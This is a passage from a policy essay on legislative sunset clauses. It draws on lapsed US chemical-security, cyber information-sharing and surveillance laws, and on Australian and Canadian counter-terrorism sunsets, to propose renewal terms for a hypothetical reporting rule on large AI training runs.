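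The regulated companies wanted the programme back. Peters listed Dow, BASF and several trade associations among the supporters of a five-year renewal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate in September to pass the House bill. Companies had a practical reason to want it, because they cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist themselves. More than a year after the lapse, chemical distributors told the trade publisher 3E that they had worked with Representative Laurel Lee on an amendment to restore the programme through the defence bill. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the programme was still lapsed in mid-November 2026.

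Support from developers might not be enough to save a compute rule either.

### What stopped

By the day after the expiry, the agency had cancelled its upcoming inspections. Its roughly 100 inspectors could no longer process companies' reports or handle emails about the programme, and they moved to a voluntary one called ChemLock. Four months later Kelly Murray, who headed the agency's chemical security work, described the effects in a blog post, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). She was arguing for renewal, so her estimates may overstate the harm.

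| Activity | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of listed chemicals | Compulsory above the threshold | None required; Murray estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired such chemicals in four months |
| Inspections | About 160 a month, with more than a third finding a security gap | Visits only where a company asks for one |
| Watchlist checks | About 9,000 names a month | None through the programme |
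| Orders to fix a problem | Available if a site broke its security plan | Not available |

The watchlist checks are the easiest loss to quantify. The programme vetted about 500,000 people over its lifetime and found 13 on the watchlist, or one in about 38,000. Murray estimated that in four months companies had made access decisions about some 36,000 unvetted people, who would include about one match at that rate. If both rates held, the totals by late November 2026 would be about 360,000 people and nine matches. A match doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, but the checks cost only about $500,000 a year.

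The programme has become harder to restart. The agency had 214 people working on chemical security in fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later. GAO attributes this to the government's wider job cuts of 2025, not to the lapse, although the posts may have been easier to cut without a statutory programme. Most of the voluntary site visits then stopped. When GAO recommended a voluntary form of watchlist vetting in 2026, the department rejected it, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

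### When a legal protection lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, by contrast, protects companies that choose to share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other, but does not require them to report. It mainly limits their liability, including under antitrust law, and also exempts what they share from public records requests, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

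The act had a ten-year sunset and expired on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down. The law that reopened the government on 12 November revived the act until 30 January 2026. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) records that it then lapsed for four days before being extended to 30 September 2026. The current expiry date is 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would extend the act to 2035 and update it for AI, and that 35 business associations asked negotiators in November to keep that provision.

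Paul, who now chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal here too. He wants it to bar officials from pressuring social media companies over what people post. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Peters has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials, which Paul blames for such pressure.

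There is little sign that companies shared much less. Computer Weekly judged that the effect of the autumn lapse on sharing "appears to have been limited". Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. He had noticed fewer government alerts, but attributed that to staff and budget cuts.

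These are impressions rather than counts, and the first lapse happened under mild conditions. It lasted six weeks, most people expected the act to return, and the Department of Homeland Security had said it would keep its sharing platform running. Other companies have been more nervous about losing legal protection. The carriers that threatened to stop cooperating with Section 702 feared liability, as Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas reported in *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running* (2026).

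Most compute rules require reports instead of protecting volunteers, so the chemical programme is the better guide. Its compulsory work stopped overnight.

### The day after a compute rule expires

Suppose the Great American AI Act draft became law on 1 February 2027 and most of its frontier duties lapsed three years later.

The draft gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If a developer discovers one on 25 January 2030, its report is due on 9 February, eight days after the duty to report ends. The developer could argue that it no longer has to file the report, unless a savings clause covers incidents discovered before the expiry. Reports that arrived in January might also go unread, since the federal centre that receives them would lose its authority the day the duty ends. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive copies would still have them.

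The government might not be able to use its old reports for long after a rule lapses. When GAO asked for the chemical programme's inspection data, it found that the agency no longer maintained them in a way that ensured their quality. A list of large models would go out of date even faster than a list of chemical sites. Developers could also lose confidentiality for information they had to hand over, if the section that keeps reports secret expires along with the duty to file them.

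If the rule lapsed during an audit, the developer could let its auditor finish in February or cancel the audit. An auditor that had found a weakness would have no federal centre to report it to, and if its contract required secrecy, the two companies might be the only ones who knew.

**Whistleblowers.** The draft's protection for employees would outlast the reporting duty. It should still help someone who reveals in March that the company hid an incident the previous November, before the duty expired, but perhaps not someone who reveals an incident that happened after the expiry.

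Some of the centre's staff would probably leave before its authority expires, since people who can test frontier models have other offers. Its funding might also run out first. According to Roll Call, the draft authorises $100 million for the centre in each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029, the last of which ends on 30 September 2029, four months before the centre's authority would. Congress could appropriate more, and the centre would have some income from licence fees, but neither would give an employee much reason to turn down a permanent job.

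State laws could fill part of the gap once the draft stopped overriding them. A lapsed statute would leave a larger gap if there were no state laws to replace it.

### Could a developer wait for the date?

Whether a developer could time a training run to escape the rule depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose the invented reporting statute, which ends on 31 December 2031, applied once a run passed 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP spread evenly over 100 days passes that point on the tenth day, so it would escape only if it started in late December or later. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period passes it on the 91st day, so it could start in early October and still escape. Runs just above the threshold would therefore be much easier to time than frontier runs.

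The invented statute applies to planned runs, so a developer with a run scheduled for January would have to mention it in its last quarterly notice. The ministry, however, would have almost no time to ask about it.

Few leading developers would put off training just to avoid a questionnaire. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 50% in three months, so a developer that waited would fall behind. Holding back a finished model for a few weeks would be less of a setback and could let the developer avoid more requirements. If S. 2938's ban on releasing a model without complying expired with its testing programme, a developer that finished a model in the programme's last month would have a strong reason to delay release until the ban ended.

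A company that planned around a lapse would also be taking a risk, because Congress often renews laws late. Planning around the cyber law's second expiry would have gained a company four days before Congress renewed the law. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, that renewal was also retroactive to the original expiry in September 2025. A legislature could try to restore a reporting duty in the same way, though developers would have good grounds to object to fines for breaking a rule that wasn't in force at the time.

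### Does a lapse show whether the rule was needed?

Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" when the chemical standards ended. He told Bloomberg Government that companies had had years to secure their sites and were not going to tear down their fences. Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked for a study of what ending the programme would do, and said he guessed they would now find out from the lapse itself.

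Supporters of sunsets can reasonably reply that if a rule ends and nothing gets worse, people were paying for a rule they didn't need, and would never have found out if it had been permanent. The chemical programme's earlier record gives this reply some support. A 2014 report for Senator Tom Coburn called it "a broken program that is not making us measurably safer", according to Insurance Journal (2014).

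More than three years later, the effects of the lapse are still unknown. The agency told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed them. An assessment would have lacked a baseline, because the department hadn't measured how far the programme reduced each site's vulnerability. GAO had pointed out this omission earlier, according to HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. If a third of inspections still found gaps after 15 years, that could mean the inspections were necessary or that they weren't working.

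The absence of an attack since the standards lapsed is weak evidence about whether they worked. If they had prevented one attack every twenty years on average, there would still be about an 85 percent chance of seeing none in the first 40 months without them. Existing fences also stay up for a while, whether or not they would have been built without the rule. New sites, which never had to build a fence, would be more informative.

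To find out whether a lapsed rule was needed, researchers would have to study events more common than attacks and include a group for which the law didn't change. Chemical sites regulated under the maritime security law were exempt from the standards that lapsed in July 2023, and they kept their own rules. Researchers could compare thefts, break-ins and failed security tests at those sites with the same events at formerly covered sites, before and after the lapse.

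The most useful evidence of what is lost when a compute rule lapses might come from incidents that outsiders uncover. Say developers reported twelve serious incidents a year under the rule, and journalists and security researchers independently found four of them. If outsiders still found about four a year after the lapse, and developers disclosed nothing else, roughly eight a year would probably be going unseen. If developers kept disclosing about twelve voluntarily, the reporting duty was adding little. The ministry's own records also matter, because a rule whose reports never led anyone to fix a model, warn a company or change a policy may not have been worth keeping, even if the reports stopped the day it expired.

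Someone has to collect this evidence both before and after the rule expires. If the statute's data collection ends along with its duties, as it did for the chemical standards, people will lack most of the evidence they need to judge the lapse.

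## Which renewal terms would make narrowing more likely?

An expiry date alone does not settle what legislators will know when they vote on renewal, what they may amend, or what happens if they do nothing. Drafters can settle some of these points in the statute. The closest comparative research on whether this helps concerns counter-terrorism laws, where governments have often accepted an expiry date in exchange for new powers.

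### What happened to counter-terrorism sunsets

In June 2003 the Australian Parliament let ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, seek warrants to compel people to answer questions and to hold them for up to seven days. The original bill would have covered children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention. Those parts were removed over fifteen months of debate and several committee inquiries. According to *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016), the opposition accepted the rest only because the powers would expire after three years.

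At the first renewal, a parliamentary committee recommended a five-year term, but Parliament chose ten. In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent official who reviewed these laws, concluded that the questioning power was useful but found no real or hypothetical scenario that required the detention power, which ASIO had never asked to use. In 2014, before the scheduled review, Parliament extended both powers to September 2018, citing the fighting in Iraq and Syria.

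Walker had also made nine recommendations about questioning. Six would have constrained the power. Parliament adopted one of these six, ending officers' power to kill a person who was trying to avoid being taken into custody and could not be detained in any other way. It also adopted two of the other three, ending the requirement that questioning be a last resort and widening the offences for disobeying a warrant. Parliament did not repeal the detention power until 2020.

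McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, distinguish scrutiny of a law before it passes from review afterwards. The ASIO powers received plenty of scrutiny but little effective review. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, thinks this is typical. She argues that legislators who insist on an expiry date make an overbroad law easier to pass, and that renewal then fails to correct it.

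In Canada, two powers did lapse after five years. Under the Anti-terrorism Act of 2001, judges could compel people to answer questions and police could make preventive arrests. Parliament was supposed to review the whole act after three years, but Roach (2007), in *Better Late than Never?*, reports that the committees did not finish until March 2007, a month after the renewal debate. Forcese, in *Fixing the deficiencies in parliamentary review of anti-terrorism law*, says that membership of the House of Commons committee changed between the hearings and the drafting of its report. He considers the British and Australian review systems much better. Yet the Canadian powers ended because a minority government couldn't find the votes to keep them. By January 2008 a Senate committee was hearing witnesses on a bill about the same two powers.

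In October 2016 the House of Commons approved, without debate, an order continuing the home secretary's power to restrict the movements and activities of terrorism suspects, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). *Do sunset clauses work* (2016) describes a paper in which Blackbourn compared three British and two Australian laws and concluded that their sunset clauses did not enable parliaments to hold governments to account.

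De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, conclude that expiry dates can restore accountability only if a high-quality, evidence-based review accompanies them. Walker's report suggests that members also need a chance to turn the review's findings into amendments, and that the government must need some of their votes.

### A narrower rule to fall back on

If a whole rule disappears at expiry, legislators who want to keep part of it may have to accept a much broader renewal. Drafters can relieve that pressure by including in the statute a narrower rule that takes effect when the original expires. The best evidence for this comes from Oregon's school budgets, where officials could threaten voters less effectively once the state guaranteed the previous year's spending.

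American surveillance law also has a fallback, a separate court order for each target, but it is so much narrower than Section 702 that officials treat relying on it as losing the programme. A fallback will moderate the vote only if most members could accept it for a year or two.

If legislators find the stopgap too comfortable, they may never pass a renewal, and a measure that drafters chose years earlier becomes the lasting rule. The government may also replace a lapsed power by other means. Mother Jones notes that American agencies can legally buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A ministry that could no longer question developers might try to buy usage figures from data centre operators.

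Separate expiry dates are a simple way to create a fallback. If the duty to answer questions expires two years before the duty to send notices, the second stays in place even if the first lapses. Members can also vote on the heavier duty alone, much as Congress chose among the Defense Production Act's titles in 1953. But one line in a larger bill can extend every date at once, without anyone having to consider the duties separately.

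### Keeping expansions out of the renewal

A clean renewal extends a rule without changing it. If Congress had renewed Section 702 this way in 2024, it would have had to vote separately on the wider definition of a service provider.

Canada wrote a strict version of this into its Criminal Code. Parliament could extend the two anti-terrorism powers by a simple resolution, but the resolution could set only the length of the extension, so it could not add new powers or new safeguards. In a 2007 debate recorded by openparliament.ca, a supporter of the motion said it left out changes that had already been recommended because the code did not allow them.

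A better design would let members amend the renewal only to narrow it, for instance by raising the threshold, deleting a duty or ending another agency's access. Members could then cut back a rule that had grown too broad, but nobody could use the deadline to expand it. Someone would still have to judge whether an amendment narrows the rule. For example, replacing forty written questions with one inspection could make a duty lighter or heavier.

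Congress can guarantee such a vote by writing expedited procedures into a statute. These give committees a deadline to release a certain kind of bill, limit debate and usually forbid amendments. Congress has handled many trade agreements this way. Under such procedures, one senator could not have blocked a vote on renewing the chemical security programme in 2023. However, each chamber controls its own rules and can set the procedures aside, as the House did in April 2008 when it stopped the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia.

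Most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, and courts can strike down laws that break the limit. The US Constitution has no such rule. A single-subject rule would probably have kept the ban on a digital dollar out of the House's Section 702 bill in April 2026. It probably wouldn't have kept out the 2024 definition, because both the definition and the renewal concern surveillance.

A single-subject rule can't prevent a trade between two bills. Texas has such a rule, but Dan Patrick still held back the medical board's renewal in 2017 to press for a bathroom law. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) attributes Section 702's lapse to President Trump's similar attempt to tie its renewal to a voting bill he couldn't get passed.

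### Why a ban on widening cannot bind the next legislature

Suppose the invented reporting statute says that no renewal may lower the threshold below 10^26 FLOP. A later legislature could pass a renewal that repeals that restriction and sets the threshold at 10^25. In the United States, a repeal needs only the same constitutional steps as any other law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Authority Statements and Repeal Legislation*.

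In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court stated the underlying principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." Judge Bumatay reasoned in an opinion that Congress cannot add to the Constitution's requirements for passing laws, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the principle that a legislature can't bind its successors. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, they argue that a legislature should be able to pass, for example, a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority for repeal. However, drafters can't count on courts to agree.

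A ban on widening could still work as a rule of procedure within a chamber. Any member could object to a renewal that widened the rule, and the majority would have to vote openly to waive the objection. Majorities can do that fairly easily, so the ban would mainly make any widening visible.

The statute can also specify how courts should read a renewal that doesn't mention scope. Zhao (2024) accepts that courts must follow a later statute that explicitly overturns an earlier commitment, but argues that they can still help hold legislatures to their commitments. A clause could state that renewal does not approve any interpretation the government has kept secret. This would have undercut the government's argument that Congress had approved bulk collection by renewing section 215. It would not prevent a renewal from explicitly widening the rule.

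### Publication before the vote

In April 2026, leaders needed votes for a short extension of Section 702, which gave some leverage to senators who wanted the surveillance court's latest ruling made public. The senators secured a declassification deal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The House then passed the extension by 261 to 111, CyberScoop reported. The ruling was still secret in mid-November. Publication is useful to members only if it comes before they vote.

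Published figures can also mislead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, draws on press reports about the secret ruling. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to pull out Americans' communications without logging this as searches. The unlogged searches were left out of the audits and the yearly count, while the FBI's director was telling Congress that the bureau's searches were more than 99 percent compliant. A compute ministry could similarly report few "questions" if it handled most enquiries by telephone and counted only letters.

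An auditor with access to the ministry's files would be harder to mislead. The statute could also end some of the ministry's powers early, without a new vote, if the ministry withheld records. This would press the ministry to cooperate, since it is the body that most wants a renewal. But a minister who disliked the rule could end the rule by refusing to cooperate, so the penalty should remove only the heavier duties.

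### How long, and until when

A longer term gives members more evidence, but the rule may drift further. The table assumes that the largest training run grows fivefold a year and that the review ends a year before expiry.

| Term | Growth of the largest run by expiry | Quarterly reports available to the review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 125 times | 8 |
| 5 years | 3,125 times | 16 |
| 7 years | about 78,000 times | 24 |

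Lengthening the renewal term from three years to five doubles the evidence but allows 25 times as much growth. Eight reports are probably enough for a simple reporting duty that takes effect immediately. A seven-year term seems sensible only if the threshold adjusts automatically.

A legislature that starts with a short term may not keep it. The term for the ASIO powers went from three years to ten. In 2005 the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Submission Anti-Terrorism Bill (No 2) 2005* asked for preventive detention orders to lapse after four or five years, but Parliament also gave them ten.

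The time of year when a deadline falls also matters. Congress twice renewed surveillance powers through defence bills, changing only the dates, and both renewals were due in December. The 2015 reform came with a June deadline, although it had other causes too. If an election is near, supporters may rush a renewal through before a less friendly legislature takes office, as Section 702's supporters tried to do in 2026.

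An American statute that takes effect in January 2027 and lasts three, five or seven years would expire on 31 December, when defence and funding bills are often still pending. Setting the expiry six months earlier would move it to June of an odd-numbered year, well over a year before the next congressional election. Australia has less room to keep expiry dates away from elections because its parliaments last three years. In 2014 its legislators chose an expiry date about two years after the next election, which put it within about a year of the following one.

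A short extension can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen expiry date. By autumn 2026, for example, the Defense Production Act and the cyber information-sharing act had both ended up with an expiry date of 11 December, the same as government funding.

### Inquiries still open at expiry

A savings clause keeps an accidental lapse from cutting off an inquiry into a real incident, and it makes the deadline less frightening. In 2026 the Brennan Center cited Section 702's clause to argue that members of Congress should not be "fearmongered" into a renewal without new privacy protections. Goitein told KIOS that if a company challenges an order after the lapse, the surveillance court has 30 days to decide. A dispute therefore need not interrupt collection for long.

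This clause gave everyone more time, not only reformers, and Congress had still not settled the renewal nearly six months after the lapse. An agency can also prolong the effect of a savings clause by obtaining new orders or opening new inquiries just before the expiry date. Drafters can prevent this by setting an earlier cut-off for new inquiries and a final date for ending all inquiries, as Texas does when it gives an abolished agency up to a year to close.

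### A model clause

These terms could be combined in the invented statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, when it covers ten developers and the largest known training run is 10^27 FLOP. In plain words, it might read:

1. A developer that plans a training run above 10^26 FLOP must notify the ministry each quarter and answer its questions on the topics listed in this statute.
2. The duty to answer questions ends on 30 June 2029. After that, developers send one notice a year, and only for runs above 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This smaller duty ends on 30 June 2031.
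3. By 31 December 2028 an auditor independent of the ministry publishes how many developers the rule covered, what the ministry asked them, who used the answers and for what, and how officials interpret the rule. If the auditor certifies that the ministry has withheld records, the duty to answer questions ends on 31 March 2029.
4. Each chamber votes by 30 April 2029 on a bill that moves both expiry dates two years later. Members may amend this bill only to raise the threshold, remove duties, restrict the use of answers or shorten the extension.
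5. A lower threshold, a new duty or a new use of the answers needs a separate bill.
6. Instead of the two-year bill, the legislature may extend the whole rule once, unchanged, until 28 February 2030.
7. Renewal does not approve any interpretation missing from the auditor's report.
8. After a lapse, the ministry has six months to finish any inquiry that it opened before 1 April 2029 or that concerns a specific incident. It must then destroy all answers that no court case requires.

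### A calm renewal

Suppose the auditor reports in December 2028 that the rule now covers forty developers, that the ministry has questioned only eight of them, and that the police have used the answers in two fraud cases. One member proposes raising the threshold to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and another proposes barring the police from using the answers. The fourth paragraph allows both amendments. The ministry might even support the higher threshold if it has no staff to read the other reports.

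If the legislature passes nothing, the yearly notice applies instead. With fivefold growth, the largest run by then would be about 5.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or 19 times the fallback threshold of 3 × 10^27. With fourfold growth, it would be about 11 times the threshold. If growth stalled and no run exceeded the threshold, nobody would have to report.

In a quiet year, the more likely problem is that indifferent members might pass the two-year bill without debate, as the House of Commons did with its continuation order in 2016, leaving all forty developers covered. Drafters could prevent this by putting the higher threshold into the two-year bill, so that keeping the 10^26 threshold would require an ordinary bill. But they would then be betting, before the rule took effect, that smaller models would not be dangerous in 2029.

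### A renewal just after an incident

Suppose that in early April 2029, weeks before the vote, criminals use an AI model to shut down computers at several hospitals. The developer never had to report the model because it was trained with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year, training an equally capable model in January 2027 would have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. The ministry asks for a threshold of 10^25, police access to all answers and no expiry date.

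None of these requests can go into the two-year bill. The legislature can extend the rule unchanged until February 2030 and consider the requests separately, once investigators know more about the attack. Lowering the threshold may well be justified. Police access would need a reason other than the attack, because the ministry had no answers about this model for the police to read. A permanent rule would also need another reason, because the existing rule had not expired.

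A frightened majority could still put everything into one bill and override the model clause. Australia's Parliament extended the ASIO powers in 2014 through a larger bill on foreign fighters, well before the review was due. But supporters of the wider rule could not credibly warn that all reporting was about to stop, and opponents would already have the auditor's figures. A government with a secure majority would probably pass its bill anyway. A government that needed opposition votes, as Canada's did in 2007, might have to drop police access or accept another expiry date.
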